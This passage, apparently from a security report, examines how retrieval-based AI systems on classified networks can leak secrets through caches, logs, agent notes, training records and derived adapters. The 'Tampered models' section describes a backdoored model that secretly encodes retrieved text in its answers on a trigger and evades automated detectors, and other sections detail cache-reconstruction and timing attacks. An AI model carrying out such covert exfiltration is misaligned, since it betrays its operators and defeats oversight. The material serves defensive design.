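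Experiments on US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks give some idea of how well software can assign markings. *Retrieval Augmented Classification for Confidential Documents* (Chang, Kailasa and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of sorting the cables. One system judged a new cable by finding similar ones in a store, and the other was a model fine-tuned on labeled cables. Retrieval reached about 96 percent accuracy and an F1 score of up to 94 percent (F1 balances missed items against false alarms). The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 90 percent when its training set contained a balanced mix of labels and 88 percent with the original mix.

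They argue that retrieval improves security by keeping sensitive content out of the weights and under the operator's control. Staff can also add new cables by updating the index, without retraining. The reported results measure sorting, not leakage, so the claimed security benefit rests on the design alone. The store still holds the labeled cables, so it needs protection.

A sorting tool can reveal less per question than a chat system because it can return only a label. A label chosen from four classification levels conveys at most two bits, while a chat system might reproduce a whole cable.

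High scores on these cables can be misleading. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* that many cables still had classification markings in their text, such as "(S)" for secret at the start of a paragraph. A simple program scored 99.0 percent accuracy with the markings present, mostly by learning to recognize them, and 86.3 percent after the researchers removed them. Scores from other studies of the cables are hard to compare unless the researchers say whether they removed such clues.

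The best model on the cleaned cables, a small language model called BERT, identified 86.7 percent of the sensitive ones. If it did equally well at labeling 1,000 unmarked sensitive documents for an agency, it would leave about 133 open to people who shouldn't see them. Some apparent mistakes may be correct, however. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), an earlier study of State Department cables, found that some of its software's apparent errors were cases where the original human marking was wrong.

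### Broad accounts and combined answers

A filter can also fail when every marking is right. Indexing software has to read every report in the store, so engineers often give it a service account, a login that belongs to a program, with access to all of them. If the chat system uses the same account to answer questions, the store receives the same login for an Orchard engineer as for a Quarry analyst and can't apply different permissions to each. The chat software then has to add the right restriction to every search, and one missing line of code could open all 1,000 reports to every user.

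A safer design passes each user's credentials to the store, which withholds forbidden passages even if the chat software makes a mistake. The indexing account can keep its broad access as long as no question-answering software can use it. This matters more in agentic retrieval, where the model may run many searches for one request. If those searches use a broad account, a user can get forbidden material without asking for it. Bodea and colleagues call misconfigured database access an overlooked risk, since weak permission settings can expose both the lists and the passages.

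Combining information is harder to control. Suppose an Orchard report records that the Alder valve sticks at 412 kelvin, and a Quarry report shows that a weapon regularly reaches that temperature in storage. One of the eight people with access to both compartments asks whether the weapon has any storage problems. The filter correctly allows both passages, and the model infers from them that the valve may jam before the weapon is used. That inference may need a higher classification than either report.

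Ten retrieved passages make 45 pairs, far fewer than a reviewer would have to check for an adapter trained on every report. Software could also block the combination of any two facts that a classification guide lists as a sensitive pair, though it would miss combinations nobody had thought of.

A user can get around such a rule by asking about the valve and the weapon on different days, then combining the answers. People could always do this with paper files, but a system that finds relevant passages in seconds makes it easier. Wallin raises a similar concern that an adversary might work out a secret from pieces declassified separately. The safest practice is to treat each answer as at least as sensitive as the most restricted passage used to produce it, and to send doubtful combinations to a classifier.

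### Tampered models

A permission filter also limits the damage from a model that someone has deliberately altered. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who trains and supplies the model for someone else's retrieval system but cannot reach the document store. The altered model performs about as well as a normal one on ordinary requests, but on a signal from the attacker, it hides the retrieved text in its answer in a form the attacker can later decode.

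In tests on medical conversations, emails and computer code, the attack succeeded 58 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the documents. Three automated defenses lowered its success rate by at most 10 percentage points. The altered behavior persisted after further training on clean data.

A hash check would not catch tampering in the original model, because the agency's copy would match that original. An agency that keeps the weights frozen still needs to trust whoever trained the model.

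The attack is harder on an air-gapped network, where the attacker needs someone inside to send the signal and carry the answer out. If the system filters before it searches, the model can disguise only passages that this person may already read. The disguised text could still get past software that checks outgoing material for copied passages. Chen and colleagues tested automated detectors, not human reviewers, who might notice that the text doesn't read like a normal answer. An agency that releases answers from a classified network therefore has good reason to have a person review them, even when the software finds nothing.

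## What remains in caches, logs and saved memory

The search software copied a passage from report 212 into the model's context so the model could answer the engineer with access to Orchard. The engineer has read the answer, 412 kelvin, and closed the window, but several parts of the system may still hold that passage or data computed from it. On an air-gapped network, the agency runs these parts itself and decides how long each keeps data.

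Commercial services publish their retention limits, which give an idea of what such systems normally keep. The table uses figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Entries without a company name describe ordinary practice, which varies.

| Where the passage may remain | Default lifetime | Who can read it | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory | Until other data overwrites it or the power goes off | Server administrators, and other programs if the hardware has a flaw | Overwriting, or switching off |
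| Attention cache kept for reuse | At least 5 minutes at Anthropic; usually 5 to 10 minutes without use at Microsoft | Server administrators; other users may be able to detect a match | Expiry, or a restart |
| Cache overflow on a drive | Up to 24 hours at OpenAI and Microsoft | Anyone who obtains the drive, unless the data is encrypted | Deletion, then sanitizing the drive before it leaves |
| Prompt and answer logs | Up to 30 days at OpenAI | Administrators and investigators | Scheduled deletion, unless a legal or safety hold applies |
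| Monitoring records | No common default | Engineers who look for faults | The monitoring tool's own deletion rule |
| Crash dumps | Often until someone deletes them | Engineers who diagnose the crash | Manual deletion or a cleanup program |
| Backups | As long as the backup schedule says | Backup administrators | Expiry of the last copy |
| An agent's saved notes | Until deleted at OpenAI | The agent, and anyone who can open its files | Deleting the notes and everything copied from them |

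### The attention cache in memory and on disk

The passage and its attention cache are in the graphics processor's memory while the model writes its answer, and they can stay there afterward. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits found that one program could read data another had left in part of the chip's memory on several makes of graphics processor. The company used this flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. The flaw did not affect processors from Nvidia, the main supplier for AI servers.

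The cache is much larger than the text it comes from. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers has 8 sets of keys and values, called heads. Every key and every value is a list of 128 numbers, and at 16-bit precision each number takes 2 bytes. The first 2 in the calculation below counts the key and the value:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A 200-word passage is roughly 270 tokens, and its cache takes up about 35 megabytes, around 30,000 times as much as the plain text. The cache for a 20,000-token file takes up about 2.6 gigabytes. The model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, so a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory has room for the weights and the caches of about twelve such files.

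Servers keep caches after answering a request because the next request often begins with the same text, and reusing the stored values saves time and money. When graphics memory fills up, the software can move caches elsewhere. Lockwood, a data storage specialist, lists the usual places as the server's main memory, a solid-state drive in the same server and remote storage. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many AI services, says most commercial installations use solid-state drives for this.

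Unlike memory, a drive keeps its contents without power, but a drive on a classified network needs protection anyway. The practical danger is that nobody realizes a drive bought to speed up the model contains passages from Orchard. An agency can turn off the cache's overflow to the drive and lose only speed, since the model can recompute the cache.

Cached text can also outlast its stated expiry time. At Anthropic, the five-minute period restarts whenever a request uses the cached text, so a popular passage could stay in memory all day, and customers cannot clear it manually. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, lists a web command that empties the cache, but it works only in a development mode that vLLM's *Security* says operators must never enable in production. Restarting the server empties the cache in memory, though files on a drive may survive.

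### Rebuilding text from a cache

OpenAI says the prompt cache holds keys and values, "not the tokens themselves." *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is little protection against someone who has both the cache and the model's weights.

Their most effective attack recovers the text one token at a time. Suppose the attacker has worked out "The Alder valve sticks at". The attacker runs their own copy of the model on those words followed by a candidate token, such as "400", and compares the resulting key with the stolen one. If the two are far apart, the attacker tries other candidates, in order of the probability the model assigns them. When the candidate is "412", the keys nearly match, and the attacker moves on to the next position.

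On Llama 3.1 8B, the best version of this attack scored 0.994 for the overlap between the recovered and original texts, where 1 is a perfect match. It needed the cache from only one layer, and the first, middle and last layers worked equally well. A simpler version, with a less carefully chosen threshold for a match, scored between 0.44 and 0.83. For a model with 1 billion weights, recovering the text from one layer took an average of about 5 seconds, or 2 seconds when the attacker tried only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary.

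One layer is a thirty-second of the cache, or about 1.1 megabytes for the 200-word passage, so a small leftover fragment could be enough if it also covers the text before the passage.

The attack depends on having the right weights. It failed completely when Luo and colleagues used the original LLaMA model on a cache from Llama 2. Fine-tuning made a cache harder to read but did not make it safe. When they used Llama 3.1 8B on a cache from a fine-tuned version of the same model, the best scores were 0.87 for the first layer, 0.23 for the middle one and 0.48 for the last.

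The weights of an unmodified public model are the easiest to show free of an agency's secrets, but an adversary can get the same weights and use them to read a stolen cache. The agency should therefore protect the cache as if it were the passage itself.

Encryption would help protect caches, but Luo and colleagues say operators almost always store and transfer them unencrypted because encrypting gigabytes of data slows the model down. vLLM sends caches between machines unencrypted by default, and its developers advise operators to put the machines on an isolated network. OpenAI encrypts the caches it keeps in local storage. Luo and colleagues also propose a faster method that scrambles the cache with secret matrices and shuffles its entries. In their tests, it reduced the recovered text to noise, usually slowed the model by less than 1 percent and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

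An attacker may be able to recover users' inputs and the model's outputs without copying the cache. The review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes an attack by a program running on the same computer as the model. The program observed which parts of the processor's own memory cache the model used, and when. From this it reconstructed users' inputs with an average similarity of 98.7 percent and the model's outputs with 98.0 percent. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping other programs off the machine that runs the model.

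### Caches shared between users

An attention cache shared by all users breaks the guarantee described earlier for permission filters, because its contents depend on every user's passages. The cache changes how quickly answers arrive, but not their wording.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how the sharing works. The server divides each request into blocks of tokens and labels each block with a hash of its text and the previous block's label. If a new request begins with the same blocks, the labels match and the server reuses the stored values. The labels depend only on the text, so the server does not distinguish between an Orchard engineer and a Quarry analyst. If the analyst sends a text they suspect is in an Orchard report and gets an unusually fast response, they learn that somebody has recently sent the same text.

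In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services for this kind of sharing in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent. The researchers collected 250 response times for such pairs and 250 for entirely new prompts, then tested whether the two sets differed. They found caching in eight services, seven of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model.

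Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's embedding model shared a cache between customers. Retrieval systems send whole archives through such models to build an index, so a shared cache could reveal which documents a customer was indexing. The leak was hard to exploit, however, because the researchers detected it only after the first account had sent each prompt 25 times, and indexing software normally sends each passage once. OpenAI fixed the problem before the researchers published, and at least five services made changes.

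The researchers could not extract unknown prompts in practice. An attacker has to guess the text exactly from the beginning, and each guess is added to the cache, which spoils any repeat measurement. They suggest that extraction may be easier when the attacker is missing only a few details, as with a standard form. A report with only the valve temperature blacked out would be such a case.

MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), the official record of the same weakness in vLLM, rates it 2.6 out of 10, or low severity. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) gives more cause for concern because it presents a way to detect a cached text with a single attempt. The attacker sends a group of tiny requests, then the suspected text, then immediately another group of tiny requests. If the text is cached, the server skips processing it, and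 every request waiting behind it finishes sooner.

Sun and Xiao measured success as how often the attack answered "cached" for cached text minus how often it did so for uncached text, so guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. For texts of at least 256 tokens, the attack scored 0.98 or more on a server running at up to half its capacity. The passage from report 212 is long enough, at 270 tokens. The attack works best when few other requests arrive at once, and a classified system with 72 users would often be quiet. But Sun and Xiao tested their own servers, not a commercial service, and the attacker must already know the text they are looking for.

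Attempts to disguise the faster responses did not work well. When the server delayed only the response that had benefited from the cache, the attacker still scored between 0.96 and 0.99 by timing the other requests. Cutting the score to 0.1 with random delays required average waits of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response on an otherwise idle server. Sun and Xiao also prove that any cache that gives users no information about other people's texts gives them no speed benefit from those texts either.

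Some designs share only text that seems harmless. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes one, SafeKV, which keeps new cache entries private until software has checked them for 34 categories of sensitive information and language models have reviewed the doubtful cases. Such a check might recognize a phone number, but it would have no basis for flagging a valve's sticking temperature as secret.

Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of people who may see the same information. In vLLM, an operator can set this up by adding a secret random value, called a salt, to each request. Only requests with the same salt can share cached text. By default, requests have no salt, so everyone shares the cache. The example network would need three salts, one for the 42 people with access only to Orchard, one for the 22 with access only to Quarry and one for the eight with both. If those eight used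 the Orchard salt, the 42 people with access only to Orchard could test whether the eight's requests contained particular Quarry passages.

Keeping a separate cache for each user reduces speed, but estimates of the loss differ. *CachePrune* (2026) says that limiting reuse to a single user's session removes much of the benefit of caching. Gu and colleagues expect per-user caches to keep many of the benefits, because different people rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. Fifty engineers who all ask about one long manual would be an exception, but letting people with identical permissions share a salt would preserve most of the benefit in that case.

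Every request to the server has to include a salt. Chat software that sends all requests through one account can undo the separation the salt provides, much as a service account with broad access undoes a permission filter. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates whether OpenRouter has this problem, and Sun and Xiao report that some relay services combine their customers' identities.

### Logs, monitoring records and backups

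Logs can create a second archive. A typical log entry contains the full prompt, which in a retrieval system includes the retrieved passages. If the system retrieves ten 200-word passages for each question, a log of 1,000 questions contains 2 million words of retrieved text, as many as all 1,000 reports. Many passages will be repeated, but the log also shows which ones people found useful. Unless the agency also filters the log by compartment, anyone who can open it can read Orchard and Quarry passages together.

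OpenAI's safety logs may include prompts, answers and the results of automated checks. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of these logs. Conversations, uploaded files and agent sessions still stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has zero data retention for other uses. OpenAI may also withdraw zero data retention for a particular model.

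Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says zero data retention is unavailable for these models unless the company expressly authorizes it. The rule also covers customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An agency that tests a system on a commercial service and then installs it on an air-gapped network may therefore face different retention rules in the two places.

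Monitoring tools make further copies. German describes Arize AI, whose software tests and monitors retrieval systems and helps engineers find errors. To work out why an answer was wrong, an engineer usually needs the question, the passages and the answer, so these records tend to contain the same secrets as the prompt log. The engineer may have no other reason to read Orchard reports.

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory, saved to a drive when the program fails. If the server crashes while processing the valve question, the dump may contain the passage even if the chat software deletes every session. Dumps are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as documents. The people most likely to want one may be the vendor's engineers, who are outside the network. The agency can turn dumps off, or classify them at the server's level and delete them after the repair.

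Data can remain in backups after it has been deleted everywhere else. If a nightly backup copies the log at midnight and the agency keeps backups for a year, deleting the log the next morning leaves the backup copy in place for the remainder of that year. Some agencies may prefer to leave session logs out of backups. Others could encrypt each day's log with its own key and later destroy the key, which makes every backup copy of that log unreadable.

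Chatbot logs and caches have already leaked user data. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' chats, open to the internet. In March 2023 a bug in caching software used by ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. Neither leak involved the models' weights, so keeping the weights frozen would not have prevented them.

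### An agent's saved notes

An AI agent that works on a task over several days often saves notes for itself in files, because its context is limited and ends with the session. At the start of the next session, the software loads some of these notes into the context so the agent can continue where it stopped.

Suppose one of the eight people with access to both compartments asks an agent to review a weapon's storage problems. The agent saves the note "Alder valve may jam in storage; see report 212." The note combines Orchard and Quarry information, but it has no classification marking unless the software adds one. If the agent saves it in a project folder, a colleague with access only to Orchard may open it, or that colleague's agent may read it during another task.

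If the user leaves Orchard, the search filter immediately stops returning its 600 reports, but the agent can still read its old notes about them. Deleting report 212 from the document store doesn't delete those notes either.

A safer system would give each note the markings of the most restricted passages in the agent's context when it wrote the note, including markings from other notes. It would keep notes in the document store, behind the same filter as the reports. The marking rule would probably mark many harmless notes too strictly, since an agent that had read one Orchard passage might then write a note only about its schedule.

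Saved notes affect later answers much as training does, without changing the weights. For classification, they differ from training because a person can read a note, decide what it reveals and delete it. Deleting a note may not remove all its information, because an agent may have summarized it in another note. Some services also delay deletion. OpenAI removes data from its older Assistants service 30 days after the customer deletes it, and indefinitely keeps anything the customer doesn't delete.

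### How records become training data

Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged while the system runs, but the records it saves can become training data for the next model. Suppose the model misreads the passage and answers "431 kelvin". The engineer marks the answer as wrong and types "412". The software saves the question, the passage, the wrong answer and the correction. Six months later, a team trying to improve the system fine-tunes the model on all the corrected answers.

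The correction is ideal for fine-tuning because it pairs a question with the right answer. Ratings can have a similar effect. If users approve the answer "412 kelvin", training on their ratings makes that answer more likely. The team doing the training may never have opened report 212, and may describe its data as "user feedback" without realizing that it contains Secret Restricted Data. The new weights then raise all the problems of a model trained directly on the reports.

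Commercial terms often keep business customers' data out of training. OpenAI has not trained on data from its developer service since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic says it never trains on data retained from its developer service without the customer's express permission. Consumer accounts can be different. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*, an unofficial guide to privacy terms, unless the user opts out, Anthropic has used consumer chats for training since August 2025 and keeps them for up to five years. An employee who pastes a sensitive but unclassified document into a personal account could therefore be contributing training data to a future model.

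On an air-gapped network, the developer can't collect the logs, so the agency's own staff are the main risk. A written ban on training is useful but easy to forget when a new team takes over the system. A stronger control is to store logs where training software has no permission to read them, and to require a classification review before anyone turns them into a dataset. If no adapter is loaded, the hash check described earlier can confirm that nobody has trained the running model on the logs. The agency should apply the same check to the embedding model and to any software that ranks search results, since engineers may want to use click records to improve it.

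An ordinary attention cache does not create this problem by itself, because the model computes it with fixed weights. Some researchers instead train caches on documents.

### Deletion and the duty to keep records

An agency may be legally required to keep some of the data from a session, even though deleting everything when the session ends would be the simplest way to protect the passage. The Department of Energy's policy on generative AI warns that prompts and answers may count as federal records, which agencies may destroy only under schedules approved by the National Archives. Prompts and answers may also be subject to freedom of information requests, and someone would then have to check them for classified information before release. The policy exempts national security systems, but agencies that run them must still follow records law.

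Investigators need records too. If an insider uses the system to copy all 600 Orchard reports, the evidence is in the logs. After a filter failure, the agency has to find out who saw which passages, which it can't do if every session has been deleted.

Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order stopped applying to new logs that September.

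An agency can reduce the conflict by keeping the text out of the audit record. For the valve question, the record could list the user, the time, the identifier, version and markings of the passage from report 212, and the digest of the weights. An investigator with access to Orchard could then look up the passage in the document store, so the log would not need a copy. The caches, the session and any debugging records could expire within hours. If the answer counts as a federal record, the agency could file it with Orchard's other documents.

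Replacing the text with a hash would not always hide it. Anyone who suspects that an entry stands for "The Alder valve sticks at" followed by a temperature can hash the sentence with each whole number up to 1,000 and see which result matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Commercial terms may also treat hashes as less sensitive than text. Google Cloud uses hashes to cache prompts for Claude models. It uses the hashes for nothing else, but says its additional protections for customer data do not apply to them.

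Even an audit record without any text can be sensitive. If it shows that twelve engineers looked up the Alder valve in one week, a reader could guess that the valve has a problem. The agency therefore has to protect the record at Orchard's level and limit it to auditors with access to that compartment.

Retrieval software can log which passages it supplied to the model. When a fine-tuned model answers from its weights, the log can show who asked and what the model wrote, but not which reports the answer came from. An investigator who found "412 kelvin" in an unauthorized person's log would have to search the training documents for the source, and might find the same figure in several of them.

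## Where reading documents becomes a form of training

A model with report 212 in its context can answer questions as if it had learned the report, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning: the model picks up a fact or a task from the text in its context and loses it when that text is gone. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, measured the effect on six simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. A small model got 0.3 percent of the answers right without examples, usually repeating the input, and 89.3 percent right with 16 worked examples in its context.

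*Context Collapse* (2026) says in-context learning blurs the boundary between training a model and running it. Some researchers go further and argue that a model in effect trains itself as it reads. Several newer methods create files that store the effect of reading documents, so the model can answer later without the documents, and these files can hold secrets.

### How attention can imitate a training step

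The argument is easiest to follow with a model that has one weight, W, and predicts y = Wx. Suppose that W starts at 0 and that there are two examples, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4. The question is what goes with 3. In gradient descent, the step-by-step training described earlier, one step changes the weight by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and the right answer in example i, and η sets the step size. With η at 0.4, the change is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2. The trained model predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

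An attention layer can produce the same answer without changing W. It multiplies the question (the query), 3, by each example's input (a key), which gives scores of 3 and 6. It then multiplies each example's answer (a value) by its score, adds the results to get 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplies that total by 0.2 to get 6.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a simplified attention layer can have weights that make it do this for any set of such examples. The simplified layer leaves out the operation that converts attention scores into shares adding up to one. When the researchers trained such layers on randomly generated problems, the layers came to behave almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how transformers, the networks behind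 most language models, learn from context.

### Context as a temporary weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general result, which also holds for ordinary attention. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for one token without the document in context, and a_C the output with it. In the simplest version of the proof, the document has the same effect as changing W by

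$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

The formula changes W by just enough to produce, for this token, the same difference the document makes. For example, let W be the row (1, 2), a be (1, 0) and a_C be (1, 3). W times a, the output without the document, is 1, and W times a_C, the output with it, is 7. The formula gives a change of (6, 0), so the new weights are (7, 2), and multiplying these by a also gives 7. The change always has rank 1, like a LoRA adapter with a single column and a single row.

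The update is correct only for that token. For another token with an attention output of (0, 1), the old and new weights both give 2, even if the document would have changed that token's output. Each token therefore needs its own update. Dherin and colleagues also stress that the hardware never computes these updates. It runs the original weights with the document in context, and the formula describes a different calculation that would give the same result.

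In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the designs of current language models and tested it on Google's Gemma 3. In one test, they prompted the model for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, computed new weights for every token and got the same forecast. With less precise arithmetic, the simplest formula matched only 87.5 percent of the tokens, but a more stable version matched all of them.

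If an engineer computed such an update from report 212 and saved it, the file would need the same protection as the attention cache because it would be derived from the report. Ordinary retrieval never creates such a file.

### Whether real language models do this

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that a transformer's ability to imitate gradient descent doesn't show that ordinary language models do so. At LLaMA's size, some matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99 percent zeros. The matrices in LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, have far fewer weights close to zero.

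Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-7B the same eight labeled news articles in ten different orders, and the probabilities it gave to possible answers changed considerably. Order makes no difference in standard gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. Fine-tuning also needed more examples than in-context learning. A model fine-tuned on eight articles sorted news with 42 percent accuracy, and one fine-tuned on 512 reached 69 percent, which was comparable to in-context learning with only a few. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis."

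*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that order does matter if training uses the examples one at a time. This answers only part of the objection, because Shen and colleagues also tested two common variants of gradient descent and found in-context learning significantly more sensitive to order than either.

Work from 2026 makes narrower claims. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) link in-context learning to a form of reinforcement learning for contexts that contain earlier attempts and their scores, but they say the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Goldwaser and colleagues, in a 2026 conference paper, say their exact weight updates don't show that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on some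 suitably chosen error, so writing them that way proves little by itself.

Skianis and Likas found that models fine-tuned on the 16 examples gave the same answer as the model that read them on 81 to 83 percent of test items. But when the reading model was wrong, the fine-tuned models repeated its mistake only 13 to 18 percent of the time. Much of the agreement therefore came from both being right, which is weak evidence that they work the same way.

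The dispute is about what happens during the calculation. An agency doesn't need to wait for it to be settled, because a hash check on a frozen weight file gives the same result under either theory.

### Context distillation and trained caches

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) proves a lower limit on how much information about documents a file must store to replace them in the context. The limit rises as the model's answers get closer to those it would give after reading the documents. If the valve's sticking temperature is equally likely to be any of 1,024 values, a file that always leads the model to the right one must hold at least 10 bits about it. A supplier's evidence that such a file works well is therefore also evidence that it reveals the documents' contents.

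The most direct way to make one is context distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta_c}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here c is the document, x is a question and y is an answer. The original weights are θ, the new ones are θ_c, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The original model, with report 212 in its context, gives "412" a high probability. Training then adjusts θ_c until the model gives "412" a similar probability without the report.

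Distillation can change every weight, as it did when Skianis and Likas used it for comparison, or only an adapter. It also leaves a training file of questions and answers about the reports. The answers contain information from the reports, even though a team might accurately describe the file as the model's own output.

A trained cache stores the same kind of information outside the model's weights. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains the attention cache's keys and values while every weight in the model stays frozen. Training starts from the ordinary cache for the first part of the documents. The model then asks and answers questions about one section at a time, and training adjusts the cache until the model gives the same answers with the cache as it does with the section itself.

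On long medical records and scientific papers, these caches matched the quality of reading the documents in full and used 38.6 times less memory on average than an ordinary cache. A simpler version, trained only to predict the documents' text, did badly on other kinds of questions but memorized the text perfectly, so it is in effect a copy of the documents.

Even with the memory savings, a Llama 3.1 8B trained cache the size of 2,048 tokens would be a file of about 268 megabytes, 22 times the size of the plain text of all 1,000 reports in the example.

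Trained caches can be combined. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate caches on the annual reports of four companies, including AMD and Pepsi, and joined them in pairs without further training. The model answered questions about two companies better with both caches than with one. An agency could train one cache on Orchard and another on Quarry, and load the two together only for the eight people with access to both. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large document collections and also trains only the keys and values.

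Server software loads a trained cache into the same memory as an ordinary one, so staff could confuse the two. They can delete an ordinary cache at any time and recompute it in seconds. A trained cache takes about 30 minutes to make on a server with eight high-end graphics processors, so someone will want to keep it, and a rule that treats all caches as temporary would not cover the saved copy.

### Adapters without a training run

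Charakorn and colleagues avoid training on each document by using a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. The frozen base model reads the document, and the hypernetwork converts the model's internal activations into a LoRA adapter in less than a second. In one test, they hid a four-digit number in filler text. Given only the adapter and a question, the model recovered the number almost every time from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times as much as it could read at once.

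Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, did this for a model with 284 billion weights. Given the preceding tokens of a document, the model predicted the next one correctly 84.9 percent of the time with the document's adapter and 63.4 percent without it. They focused the hypernetwork's training on difficult tokens such as names and numbers, which are often the secret part of a classified report.

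They expect the method to be most useful when the system both loads the adapter and puts the document in the context. Such a system would look like ordinary retrieval to its users, but it would keep an adapter for every document it had processed. The hypernetwork itself contains none of the agency's secrets as long as nobody trains it on the agency's documents.

Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) show in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* how easily someone can query one of these adapters. With an adapter made from an Italian recipe, the model correctly named the cheese. When the researchers averaged the adapter files for a group of physics papers, the model could often name the papers' shared field. Averaging the adapter files for the Orchard reports might reveal the project's subject.

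They also note that the same document always produces the same adapter. The hypernetwork they used is public, so an adversary who had a stolen adapter and a copy of report 212 with only the temperature blacked out could generate an adapter for each possible temperature and see which one matched.

An AI model can also edit another model's weights directly. Skianis and Likas gave leading commercial models 16 examples of a task and access to a small model's weights. The commercial models could not calculate gradients and could run the small model at most 50 times. The edited models did about as well as fine-tuned ones when the editor finished within its limit. A typical edit by Claude Fable 5.1 changed 8,512 of the small model's 494 million weights.

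Those edits depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers rephrased the questions, accuracy fell to 13 percent for models edited by Fable 5.1, compared with 89 percent for a model with the examples in its context. A classifier who questioned an edited model in ordinary language might therefore miss the change, but a hash check would detect it.

### Weights that change while the model runs

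*PatchKV* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a cache with a change to the weights. To save memory, the software discards most of a document's attention cache, which makes answers worse. It then compares the model's activations when using the full cache to those when using the reduced one, and solves an equation for the weight change that best makes up the difference. It adds this change to the base weights, where it stays while users ask about the document.

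The weight change carries information that the smaller cache lacks. In one test, reducing the cache to a fifth of its size raised the model's perplexity on answers from 8.8 to 18.2, and the best weight change lowered it to 12.2.

Other systems keep learning as they run, an approach researchers call test-time training. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe two designs, TTT and Titans, that update a fixed-size memory as they read, using steps similar to gradient descent. Developers have to train these models from scratch, and when Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had shown that the designs worked at large scale.

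If the software resets the memory after every session, the memory is much like an ordinary cache. If it doesn't, what the model read for an Orchard engineer can affect its answers to a Quarry analyst. As with fine-tuned weights, a search filter can't prevent this.

*vSFT* (2026) describes an agent that updates its weights while it works, in response to a supervisor's spoken or written corrections. A hypernetwork turns the corrections into an adapter. If an engineer tells such an agent that the valve sticks at 412 kelvin, the figure can affect the weights immediately, without a later training run. The system can also store the corrections as text and generate the adapter only when it needs one. This helps with classification because a reviewer can read what went into the adapter.

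### Search models tuned on the document store

An agency can train the software that finds passages without changing its language model. Engineers might tune an embedding model on pairs of related reports, or on records of which results users opened, so that a search for "Alder" finds reports that use the valve's part number.

Mansuri and colleagues trained a small addition of this kind, with about 262,000 weights, on pairs of scientific papers in which one cites the other. They kept the base model and the hypernetwork frozen. If an agency did the same with citations between classified reports, the new weights would depend on those reports, even if training used only their titles and summaries.

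A tuned search model produces lists of numbers instead of sentences, so it probably wouldn't output the valve's temperature. But it could still reveal a connection between the valve and a weapon, and that connection may itself be classified. If training places the list for "Alder valve" unusually close to the list for a weapon's name, anyone who has the model can compare the two and guess that the weapon uses the valve.

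The table compares these methods with ordinary retrieval.

| Method | File produced | How it depends on the documents | Base weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | Temporary attention cache | Fixed arithmetic on the retrieved passages | Unchanged |
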